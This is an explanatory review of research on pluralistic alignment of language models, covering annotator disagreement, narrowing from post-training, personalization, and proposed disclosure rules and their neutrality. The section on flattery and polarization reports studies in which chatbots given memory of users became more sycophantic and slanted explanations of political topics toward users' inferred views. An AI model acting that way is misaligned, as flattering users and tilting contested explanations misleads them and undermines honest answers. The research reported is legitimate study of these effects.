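Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person rated five model responses on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts were about gender, and a small model without safety training wrote the responses, so some were hostile. People who rated the same response gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

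Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers do not report the size of each training set, so the approximate sizes below are calculated from their 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels available | Fall in toxicity score |
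|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | 0.039 |

Requiring full consensus left about a twentieth as many labels as keeping them all, so its poor result may come from having less data rather than from losing the disagreement. The experiment did not control for this. But the amount of data cannot explain the whole ranking, because averaging did much better than majority vote with the same number of labels.

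A more likely explanation for that gap is how majority voting works with about three raters and a five-point scale. If three people rate a response 1, 3 and 5, no rating has a majority, and the software picked one of them at random. Two raters who disagree always tie. Majority voting therefore often meant picking one rater's answer at random, which is why it did hardly better than random selection. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives a 3. The paper's headline result, that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, might shrink with ten or twenty raters per response.

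Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, and their results support preserving it until training. But all five treatments produced one model for everyone, so the experiment compares ways of pursuing an aggregate target. Averaging is an aggregation rule, and keeping every rating amounts to pooled feedback. The two treatments that did best were the ones that let every rating count.

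The outcome measure also limits what the study can show about whom the models serve. Raters disagreed about what is toxic, but a single AI judge scored every model by one standard. The judge agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but two experts cannot represent the 1,095 people whose differences prompted the study. A model that scores as less toxic by the judge's standard might appeal less to someone who considers that standard too strict.

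In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers about 5 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between White and Black raters' models was similar. So the choice of annotators changed behavior, but by less than the choice between averaging and majority voting did. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained for "women" or "conservatives" would still have to average over many conflicting views. The researchers did not ask whether members of a group preferred the model trained on their own group's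 ratings.

### Answers that lose but remain acceptable

A preference comparison can show that six of ten people prefer a blunt answer about a business plan, but not whether the other four would find it unacceptable or merely second best. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments that distinguish these cases by letting raters accept as many responses as they liked. Three raters, from a group of 20 people in Malaysia, judged three AI-written responses to each prompt. The 107 prompts covered local disputes, such as the use of Malay in private companies.

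On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the raters. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. One type of response came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. Chua and colleagues argue that the answers that lose in this way often reflect a legitimate local perspective. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined in forming Malaysia.

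The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Raters accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every rater had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore mostly reflects how readily raters accepted responses. Requiring all three raters to accept a response lowers it to 21.5%, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that some losing responses had merit.

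The study trained no model, so it cannot show what happens to those answers in practice. A reward model would score them all, and could give two equally acceptable responses nearly equal scores. The lower-scoring answers are lost later, when training turns a small difference in scores into near-uniform behavior.

Defenders of an aggregate target can also cite the finding. If most people would accept several answers, giving everybody one of them may bother the losing side less than one would expect from a six-to-four vote. But a majority of three can leave one person out each time, and 20 participants are too few to show whether the same people keep being left out. A developer could ask annotators which answer they prefer and which answers they could accept, then choose an answer that few reject.

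### When the candidates are too alike

Annotators can only choose between the responses they see. Someone grieving may want an answer that draws on their faith, but if every candidate is secular, their choice won't reveal that. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem is common. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about responses to everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. For each request, participants chose among a balanced response, two responses that expressed opposite values, and a standard model's default response.

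The researchers used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. In every country, people's preferences centered on balanced answers, with many people on each side. When 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The main analysis excluded cases in which participants chose the default response, so it may understate how many people were content with ordinary model output.

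The models matched neither the average preference in these countries nor the spread of preferences, perhaps because their developers relied on other annotators or other standards. Matching the average would have produced balanced answers, so this result does not show that aiming at an average makes models narrow.

Narrow candidates also weaken any training that follows. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from one model, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained a traditional response and 30% contained one that emphasized security. Asking a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers then trained models to favor each of four values. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the more varied candidates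 won about 70% to 90% of the time. A single model writing varied responses was more useful than 21 models writing independently.

In that experiment, an AI judge both supplied the preferences and picked the winners. The experiment shows that models can learn a value when the training data contain it, but not that people who hold that value liked the result. If the data contain only secular answers, an aggregate cannot give religious users' wishes their due weight, and a personalized model cannot learn what those users want.

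Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, and the median annotator took part in 26 conversations, so researchers can see how people disagree on one prompt and follow the same person across many. The older PRISM dataset only partly allows this.

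### How far training narrows a model

Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence in 2024 that alignment training narrowed the distribution of models' answers and moved it away from the public's. Later work confirms the narrowing more clearly than the move away from the public's answers.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares a version of Qwen3-14B trained only to continue text with the finished assistant. Each gave ten answers to each of 200 questions. The average number of distinct answers per question fell from 9.26 to 3.58, and the share of questions on which all ten answers were alike rose from 1% to 28.5%. Some of the lost variety may have been error, because the questions come from a test of truthfulness. Software also grouped the answers by shared wording, so the results are weak evidence of how many viewpoints disappeared.

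How closely the remaining answers resemble people's opinions depends on the survey. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) follows OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, through each stage of post-training. The later stages brought its answers closer to those in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other opinion datasets, so a developer who checked only one of the three would miss the opposite effect in another.

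The largest comparison concerns behavior more than values. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and tested how well models predicted them. In three model families, nearly every assistant predicted the responses less well than the model it was built from. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In the Qwen family, however, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

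Developers want some of this decline, since an assistant should avoid the mistakes people make in reasoning. The decline matters mainly for distributional pluralism, which would reproduce those mistakes too. It can also be avoided. Binz and colleagues found that a model trained directly on human responses predicted people better than before, by 0.28 standard deviations, even on new tasks.

A narrow default does less harm if users can change it, but one-sided training made this harder in experiments by Dierking and colleagues. The effect appeared with three common training methods and was stronger when training tied the model less closely to its starting version. The favored side also came to dominate the default answers, even on questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover. When instructed to take the other side, the models seldom refused, but mostly they could no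 longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Some could still argue for that view in their own words for a while.

These experiments deliberately pushed each model toward one side, whereas developers train on many objectives at once. The results show that a strong aggregate target can give dissenting users a default they don't want and also make it harder for them to change. Recognition tuning restored much of their ability to change it.

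### People whose views are hard to predict

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that methods for predicting individual judgments work worst for people who disagree with the majority, the people personalization is supposed to help. They tested 15 methods on 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. The methods learned from each person's earlier ratings and did not use demographics.

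For each standard deviation increase in a person's disagreement with other raters, the squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared length of the scale, or 250 on a 100-point scale. If predictions for a typical person missed by 25 points, they would miss by about 30 for someone whose disagreement was one standard deviation higher. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of methods.

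Predictions were not significantly more accurate for people who had supplied more ratings. A user with unusual views may therefore be unable to fix the problem just by using the chatbot more. But the study is correlational and did not test what happens when the amount of one person's data changes.

Some of the people who disagreed with everyone may have been careless rather than unusual, since an annotator who clicks at random is unpredictable and will also disagree with others. The finding undermines the assumption that personalization removes dissenters' disadvantage, but it doesn't favor an aggregate, because a prediction based on the average fits dissenters worst almost by definition. Personalization may still serve them better than the majority's answer does, while giving the largest benefit to people who needed it least.

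Giving a model facts about a person adds little to its predictions of that person's choices. Binz and colleagues gave models information about each participant, including age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results where available, and the effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. Profiles can also mislead a model about people whose views are unusual for their group. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which models given such a profile defaulted to the group's stereotype.

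Developers increasingly use AI to predict the preferences they do not have time to collect, which makes these errors part of the training data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited amount of human feedback when people label a fifth of the comparisons and a model predicts the rest. The paper proves that if the developer collects feedback wherever it raises average accuracy most, one group can be left badly represented even though the same amount of feedback could have met everyone's minimum needs. It also proves that suitable weights for each group can prevent this.

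Ding and colleagues' own method selects which AI-predicted labels to correct, favoring people whose preferences the AI predicts badly and any group the developer gives priority. In experiments, it recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost when AI predictions replaced all the true labels. The trained models were also better at predicting the preferences of people absent from the training data. This is more encouraging than the finding that the amount of data per person made no difference, perhaps because the corrections were selective. But the people in the training experiments were simulated, and real dissenters may be less consistent.

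### Flattery and polarization

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to test whether personalization encourages flattery. For two weeks, 38 American college students took their ordinary requests to a chatbot set up for the study, making about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history, and an AI judge checked whether the advice found any fault with the person asking.

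A short memory profile of the user made three models more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly with a profile but became 25% more agreeable with the full conversation. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Memory therefore often makes models more agreeable, but not always. All five models have since been replaced by newer ones.

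Part of the effect does not depend on the model learning about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after reading artificial conversations that did not come from the student. A long conversation alone may make a model more agreeable, which would affect a chatbot with one target for everyone as much as a personalized one.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate explanations of political topics on how closely they reflected the student's own views. The explanations moved toward those views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer them from the conversation. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. So the more accurately a chatbot can infer a user's views, the more it may slant its explanations of contested subjects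 toward them, even if nobody asked it to. Some users would consider this good service, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that chatbots should adapt only their tone.

The study did not test whether such explanations changed the students' beliefs. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) measures attitudes directly, but for a different kind of conversation. In a preregistered experiment, Democrats and Republicans in the United States talked with a chatbot that defied partisan expectations, either by disagreeing with them as a member of their own party or by agreeing with them as a member of the other. These conversations reduced polarization. A chatbot that mirrors each user would seldom have such conversations, which is a reason to let some responses surprise people. But the experiment did not include a mirroring chatbot, so it cannot show that personalization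 increases polarization. Neither study tests whether knowing a user makes a chatbot more persuasive.

### Comparisons that would test the dispute directly

Most of this evidence comes from measuring existing models or changing one step of training. Jo similarly observes that many papers on distributional pluralism audit how far models' answers depart from human opinion, but few train models to match a distribution of human values. None of the studies above applies both an aggregate and a pluralistic target to the same decision and tracks what happens to the people affected.

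To study binding decisions, researchers could give comparable groups a real budget to spend. In half the groups, a system would combine the members' rankings and recommend one plan. In the others, it would present the strongest case for each plan and leave the choice to a vote. The researchers would mainly measure whether those who lost still thought the decision was fair months later. Tessler and colleagues' experiments had no binding result, so losing had little effect on the participants. Both halves would need the same voting rule, since a different rule could itself explain any difference in the results.

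Researchers could randomly assign chatbot users to a shared default, a version that follows settings they choose, or one that infers their preferences. Asking users to rate each answer immediately would favor whichever version flatters them most. Researchers would have to ask again later, when, for example, a user with a business plan knows more about whether the sales forecast was realistic and can say whether the advice was useful. OpenAI's survey and the CoVal dataset record only judgments of single answers, so they can't show which version is more useful to users over time.

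Both experiments would need results for each subgroup as well as the average, because a simulation with two opposed subgroups has shown that overall error can be low even when errors within the subgroups are large. They would also need enough people with unusual views to measure those errors, and a representative sample may contain only a handful.

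## What a disclosure rule would require

A disclosure rule would require developers to report whose preferences went into training and what they did when those preferences conflicted. Outsiders can't judge a developer's choice of target without knowing both. The 2026 ICML workshop paper that simulated two opposed subgroups proposes such a rule for papers on pluralistic alignment. Authors would report the composition of their subgroups, estimates of preferences within each subgroup, the size of the identification gap, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture of subgroups. Readers could then distinguish a model that fits the average from one that represents the people whose preferences were averaged. A company releasing a chatbot could report the same information.

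### The four items

To report subgroup composition, a developer would state how it defined the subgroups, what share of annotators belongs to each, and how many judgments each subgroup supplied. The developer would need a record of every annotator's group, or enough linked answers from each annotator to infer it.

The item is easy to game because the developer picks the groups. In the earlier population, 70% of annotators choose a response with probability 0.8 and the other 30% with probability 0.3. If the developer divides them by month of birth, every group chooses the response about 65% of the time, and the results don't show the disagreement. A more relevant division can still hide most of it. Suppose half the annotators live in the north, where 80% belong to the larger camp, and half in the south, where 60% do. The north chooses the response 70% of the time and the south 60%. A pooled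 prediction of 65% is off by only 5 percentage points for each region, but by 15 and 35 for the two camps. Requiring developers to name their groups before they see the results would help, and so would letting an auditor choose some of the groups.

For preferences within subgroups, the workshop paper calls for a posterior, which gives the range of values that are plausible given the data and how likely each is. A single best guess would hide how little the developer knows about a small group. If 100 different people judge one pair of responses, 70 from the larger camp and 30 from the smaller, the plausible range for the share preferring one of the responses is roughly 71% to 89% in the larger camp and 14% to 46% in the smaller. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the number of people in each group. They also accept using data from other groups to make a small group's estimate more stable,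 provided the developer states the assumptions.

A developer could game this item by borrowing across groups without disclosing it, which pulls the groups' estimates together and makes them look alike. The developer could also average over many uncontroversial prompts. If a pooled model has an average squared error of 0.0525 on five disputed prompts and none on 95 others, its overall figure is about 0.0026. Groups may also use the same rating scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra et al., 2026) examines how demographic groups use a rating scale to express the severity of safety violations. A developer who didn't account for this could report differences in scale use as differences in values.

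The identification gap is the uncertainty that would remain however much more data of the same kind the developer collected. A developer can measure it by calculating every population that would have produced the same data and reporting how widely those populations differ, which requires no new data. Adding assumptions, such as that there are exactly two groups and neither holds extreme views, narrows the range without providing any new evidence about the annotators.

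A sensitivity analysis shows how much the estimates depend on the assumed mixture of subgroups. The developer repeats the analysis with different numbers and sizes of subgroups and reports what changes. A rule would have to specify how wide a range to test, because a developer who tries only 69%, 70% and 71% for the larger group can truthfully report that little changed.

### The form filled in

The table applies the form to the 70–30 population above, where a pooled model predicts 65% for everyone. In one column, the developer knows each annotator's subgroup and has enough judgments to make sampling error negligible. In the other, the developer has only the pooled share.

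| Item | Subgroups known | Only the pooled 65% known |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | 70% and 30% | Unknown, possibly a single group |
| Preferences within subgroups | 0.8 and 0.3 | Any values that average 0.65 |
| Identification gap | None. The squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.1225, or 0.0525 on average | The average squared error could be anything from 0 to 0.2275 |
| Sensitivity to the assumed mixture | None, because the developer does not assume a mixture | If the larger group's probability is taken to be 0.8, the other's falls from 0.50 to 0.05 as the larger group's assumed size rises from 50% to 80% |

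The aggregate error is zero in both columns. When the subgroups are known, most of the average error comes from the smaller group. When only the pooled share is known, the average error could be anywhere from zero, if all the annotators were alike, to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, if 65% always chose the response and 35% never did. A developer who has only the pooled share has to report that range to fill in the form honestly, because pooled judgments of one pair cannot reveal the subgroups behind them.

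If the developer knows the 70–30 split but not which judgments came from which group, the larger group's probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.93 and the smaller group's anywhere from 0 to 1. The average error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.18. A table of annotators' demographics is therefore little help in judging how well a model represents them unless it is linked to their judgments.

Reporting the errors without the preferences can also mislead. Suppose the larger group is evenly split and the smaller group always chooses the response. The pooled share is still 65% and the errors are still 0.0225 and 0.1225, even though the smaller group mostly rejects the response in the original case.

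A developer can cheaply fill in part of the form by asking some annotators the same question twice. Two people disagree at a rate of 0.455, and one person contradicts an earlier answer at a rate of 0.35. Half the difference, (0.455 − 0.35) / 2, is 0.0525, which equals the average error in the table. The developer would learn the pooled prediction's average error, but not for whom the error is larger.

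Even a complete form describes annotators rather than users. If users were split equally between the two camps, they would choose the response 55% of the time overall. The pooled prediction would then be 10 percentage points too high, and its average squared error would rise to 0.0725. Readers therefore need to know which population the developer meant to represent.

### Other reporting proposals

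Researchers had proposed standard documentation for AI systems well before this dispute. Datasheets for datasets, from Gebru and colleagues in 2018, describe a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method. Model cards, from Mitchell and colleagues in 2019, describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. CrowdWorkSheets, from Díaz and colleagues in 2022, come closest to a disclosure rule for preferences. They cover how a team chose its annotators, whether it analyzed their disagreements, and how individual answers relate to the final labels.

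Wu and Bodhwani's 2026 survey proposes a minimum standard for every result on pluralistic alignment. Authors would state:

- the objective, such as presenting several views or matching a population's answers;
- the people whose judgments define success, and the source from which the researchers drew them;
- how they collected the judgments and the candidate responses;
- how they obtained the model's answers or probabilities;
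- the measure that tests the claim, with group sizes and uncertainty for any conclusion about subgroups.

This covers gaps in the four-item form, which would not show that the candidate responses were too alike. How the model's answers are obtained matters because its sampled answers, the probabilities it assigns to each option and the percentages it states when asked can all differ. A single measure may also be insufficient. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group prefers.

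*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper by Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), calls for releasing each annotator's judgments. It argues that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) as well as for its usefulness. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. HelpSteer2's creators have since released the individual scores behind its averages. Xu and colleagues also want developers to recruit annotators the way good surveys recruit respondents, by defining the target population and setting quotas for groups within it.

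Individual judgments are harder to manipulate than a developer's summary. An outsider who suspects that the north–south division hides a conflict can try another division, if the data include enough information about each annotator. Chua and colleagues would also record the annotator's context and interpretation with each judgment. A reader could then tell whether two people disagreed about an answer or had different ideas of what "helpful" meant.

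Neither the four-item form nor a release of raw judgments shows how the developer combined those judgments. Two companies could file identical forms and then build different chatbots, one by maximizing total welfare and the other by protecting the worst-off subgroup. The four items cover what Zhong and colleagues treat as the statistical task, estimating preferences, but not the normative choice of how to aggregate them. A disclosure rule that covers this choice needs a further entry for the aggregation method and the reason for choosing it. Wu and Bodhwani come close to requiring this when they ask authors to say whether they are estimating a population's views or deliberately changing the weights, for example to make neglected views more prominent.

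For decisions that bind everyone, Xu and colleagues suggest doing what courts do. A court issues one ruling by majority vote, and the judges who disagree can put their reasons on record. A developer with an aggregate target could likewise publish a default with the main objections to it.

### What developers disclose now

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including who chose the models' objectives and how the companies hired and trained annotators. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the useful information came from papers published in 2022 and 2023.

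OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives one of the fullest accounts of its annotators. It reports about 40 contractors, with 53% based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI also published their instructions. It selected contractors partly by how well their judgments matched those of its own researchers, which may have removed some disagreement before data collection began, and it dropped ties when training the reward model. Anthropic's paper from the same year reports that the company left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. Readers need to know about such choices to interpret any reported level of agreement.

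Later documents contain much less. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI recruited or prepared annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many people made them. OpenAI's later release of the CoVal dataset is a partial exception, although it covers participants in a public survey rather than the annotators who worked on the company's products.

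Chalkidis suggests three possible reasons besides trade secrecy: companies shifted their attention to new capabilities, their methods for human feedback changed little, and AI-generated feedback replaced much of the human feedback. The last reason affects the design of a disclosure rule, because if a model judges the responses, a list of annotators leaves out the main source of the preferences. The developer should also name the model, publish the principles the model applied, and say whose judgments the developer checked it against.

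*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a broader index, confirms that companies reveal little about their data. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though 55 of the indicators were new and several others had a stricter standard. Companies averaged 31% on the indicators for how they acquire their data. IBM satisfied all of these indicators, Anthropic a quarter of them, and OpenAI 8%.

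Three of the indicators concern data that people produce for training. They cover the data's main sources, the instructions people received, and their pay, location and labor protections. None of the 100 definitions mentions how a company combined conflicting judgments, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing whether it took a majority vote.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and license. Providers must also document their key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how they obtained and curated the training data. The annex doesn't expressly require them to explain how they combined people's preferences.

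A regulator could argue that an aggregation rule is a key design choice because it helps determine what the model optimizes for. But a provider could answer that it optimized for helpful and harmless responses without saying whose idea of helpfulness prevailed. An explicit question about the aggregation rule would remove that ambiguity.

Most of this documentation is not public. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits companies that sign it to keeping their documentation up to date. Under the accompanying *Model Documentation Form*, businesses that build on a model get the information meant for them without having to ask, while regulators get theirs only on request and must state a legal basis and purpose. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which reviews 13 organizations, warns that such private disclosure cannot create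 the trust and accountability that public reporting can. That report concerns the effects of models after release, but the point applies equally to annotators and users, who have no right to request the form.

The Act does require a public summary of training content. Under the EU's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, providers can meet this duty by listing their main data collections and describing other sources in a narrative. The summary serves people with legitimate interests in the data, such as copyright holders. It might show that a company used a collection of human feedback, but not how the company handled disagreement within it.

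California's AB 2013, as enacted in 2024, is closer in purpose to the EU's public summary. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level account of their training data by January 2026. The account must cover the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, the types of labels, any personal information or copyrighted material, and any cleaning or other processing. A developer could describe majority voting as processing, but the law doesn't require it to explain how it combined people's preferences. It can therefore report that its data contain preference labels without saying how it handled disagreements among annotators.

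### Privacy and cost

Publishing results for small groups can reveal individuals' answers. Suppose a company reports that 9 of the 30 annotators in a subgroup chose a response and then, after one person leaves, that 9 of 29 did. Anyone who knows who left can work out that this person didn't choose it. If the response concerned religion or abortion, the company has disclosed a sensitive opinion without publishing a name. Dividing annotators by age, sex, religion and region at once increases the risk because it makes the groups smaller.

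A company can set a minimum group size for published results and let auditors examine the individual records under confidentiality. The minimum size would hide the smallest minorities from the public, so the auditors would have to check how the model treats them. The reward models of Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues are a more private alternative because they don't need annotators' identities. A developer could publish how annotators split on each pair of responses and how closely its models match those splits, but it would have to leave the entries on subgroups blank.

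Subgroup estimates are the most expensive requirement. To estimate the smaller camp's 30% to within about 10 percentage points, a developer needs judgments from about 80 of its members. If it recruits annotators at random, that takes about 270 people for each pair of responses. InstructGPT's 40 contractors would have been too few, however many responses each judged. Covering 100 disputed prompts would take about 27,000 judgments, roughly as many as Ali and colleagues collected for their whole study. Halving the margin of error would quadruple that to about 108,000, comparable to the entire preference datasets behind the early models that Chalkidis examined.

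A large company can afford such a study, but many academic groups cannot. A rule could require it only for widely used models and let researchers with small studies report that they had too few people to estimate subgroup preferences.

The other entries take far less work to report. A developer already knows whether it took majority votes, dropped ties, screened annotators for agreement or replaced them with a model, and could explain those choices in a page or two. Companies may still prefer to keep them secret. Wan and colleagues gave companies transparency scores ranging from 14 to 95, and attribute most of the variation to how much companies prioritize transparency.

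## Whether a disclosure rule can be neutral between the targets

Critics of aggregation wrote the four-item disclosure form, which covers subgroup composition, preferences within subgroups, the identification gap and sensitivity to the assumed mixture. A developer with an aggregate target may suspect that the form applies an opponent's standard to its model. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what it means for a rule to be neutral. Political philosophers have long debated neutrality in asking whether a state may favor some of its citizens' ideas of a good life over others.

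### Neutral aim, justification and effect

The definitions that Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, gives for states also work for disclosure rules, with targets in place of ideas of a good life:

- A rule has a neutral aim if nobody adopts it in order to make one target more or less successful.
- It has a neutral justification if the fundamental reason for it doesn't depend on judging one target better than another.
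- It has a neutral effect if, compared with some baseline, it doesn't make one target more successful than its rivals.

A policy can have a neutral intention and still favor one side. Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to make citizens respect the government more, and have no view on whether the religion is true. Patten counts this intention as neutral, yet the state favors one religion. By contrast, hardly any policy has neutral effects, since even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to flourish. Defenders of state neutrality usually set effects aside for this reason, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* cites Wall's argument that they do so too quickly.

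Aims are hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that officials may have several motives and don't always reveal them. Some philosophers therefore judge the reasons officials give in public.

Patten proposes a further sense of neutrality, neutral treatment, which requires a policy to accommodate rivals equally. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The cricketers gain little, because there are too few of them for a game, but the town has given both groups the same rights.

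### The case that the rule is neutral

None of the four items rules out a target. A developer can report that its default suits a large minority badly, then argue that a shared default is still justified. Supporters of both targets also need to know how a developer resolved disagreement. Defenders of aggregation value explicit rules because people can inspect and contest them, which is possible only if the rules are disclosed. Pluralists who object that a procedure overrode a minority need to know what the procedure was.

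Different aggregation rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so the rule can't be inferred from people's preferences alone. This is a reason to require disclosure of the aggregation rule, which the original four items leave out.

Having no disclosure rule isn't neutral either. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side. Pooled feedback is common, and if no rule requires disclosure, developers can keep using it without explaining how it settles conflicts. Fisher and colleagues also follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. On that view, a rule with some uneven effects can still be more neutral than the alternatives.

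### Whether subgroup error favors pluralism

The strongest objection is about what the form measures. Suppose three chatbots can't tell their users apart. Six in ten users want blunt advice and the other four want cautious advice. A blunt answer does 3 units of harm to someone who wanted caution, while a cautious answer does 1 unit to someone who wanted bluntness. Subgroup error here is the average squared difference between how often the chatbot is blunt and how often each subgroup wants it to be.

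| Chatbot's advice | Users who get what they prefer | Harm per ten users | Subgroup error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | 60% | 12 | 0.40 |
| Always cautious | 40% | 6 | 0.60 |
| Blunt 60% of the time, at random | 52% | 9.6 | 0.24 |

Each chatbot is best on one measure. The chatbot that randomizes its advice to match the population's split has the lowest subgroup error, but it satisfies fewer people than the blunt default and does more harm than the cautious one. Subgroup error favors a distributional target when it is applied to behavior.

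A defender of the form can reply that the workshop paper proposing it measures a reward model's predictions rather than a chatbot's behavior. A developer who keeps individual data could predict both subgroups perfectly, report no error, and still build a chatbot that gives everyone blunt advice. On this reading, the form shows whether the developer knows what people want and leaves the developer to decide how the chatbot behaves.

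This reply only partly supports a neutral justification. The Borda rule and majority voting need only pooled shares, so a developer who uses them could fairly object to reporting a failure at something it never attempted. The workshop paper addressed its form to researchers writing on pluralistic alignment, who do claim to represent subgroups, so it is fair to check that claim. Requiring the same form from every developer would hold some of them to a claim they never made, so the requirement would need a different justification, such as informing the people affected.

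### Labels, authority, subgroups and cost

The workshop paper's labels for the two kinds of model are "aggregate-fit" and "pluralism-faithful", and the second sounds like praise. An opponent could as easily call the same models "even-handed" and "fragmented". A regulator who kept the original labels would struggle to show that the rule is meant to be neutral, because the labels suggest which model to buy. Dropping them removes this objection without any drawback.

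Whether a disclosure rule is neutral between the targets also depends on the reason for it. Xu and colleagues want annotators' individual judgments released partly because they regard pluralism as valuable in itself, which is not a neutral reason. A neutral reason is that the release lets outsiders check a developer's claims, which someone could support without valuing pluralism in itself.

Critics of preference targets have a different complaint. Kazeev and Phan would put accuracy, honesty and lawfulness before what people prefer, so a developer who followed them would leave much of the form blank, and readers might take the blanks for concealment. A company can report that most users enjoy flattery without endorsing that preference or having a duty to flatter them. But if the law requires developers to publish preferences and nothing else, preferences become the main public evidence about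 every model. The rule's justification can therefore be neutral between aggregate and pluralistic targets and still rest on an assumption these critics reject, that preferences are what matters.

Someone must also choose the subgroups, and that choice determines whose losses the public sees. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate pluralism with a city deciding whether to expand car-free streets. If the city divides residents by district, its report may not show how people with limited mobility would fare. Using more subgroups doesn't fully solve this because, as Wu and Bodhwani warn, an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may depend on far fewer respondents than an estimate for one gender.

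This is a serious problem, but it affects both targets. The developer of a steerable chatbot also has to decide which groups or perspectives to test. The choice of subgroups can favor some people over others without favoring either target, so the aim and justification can still be neutral between aggregation and pluralism.

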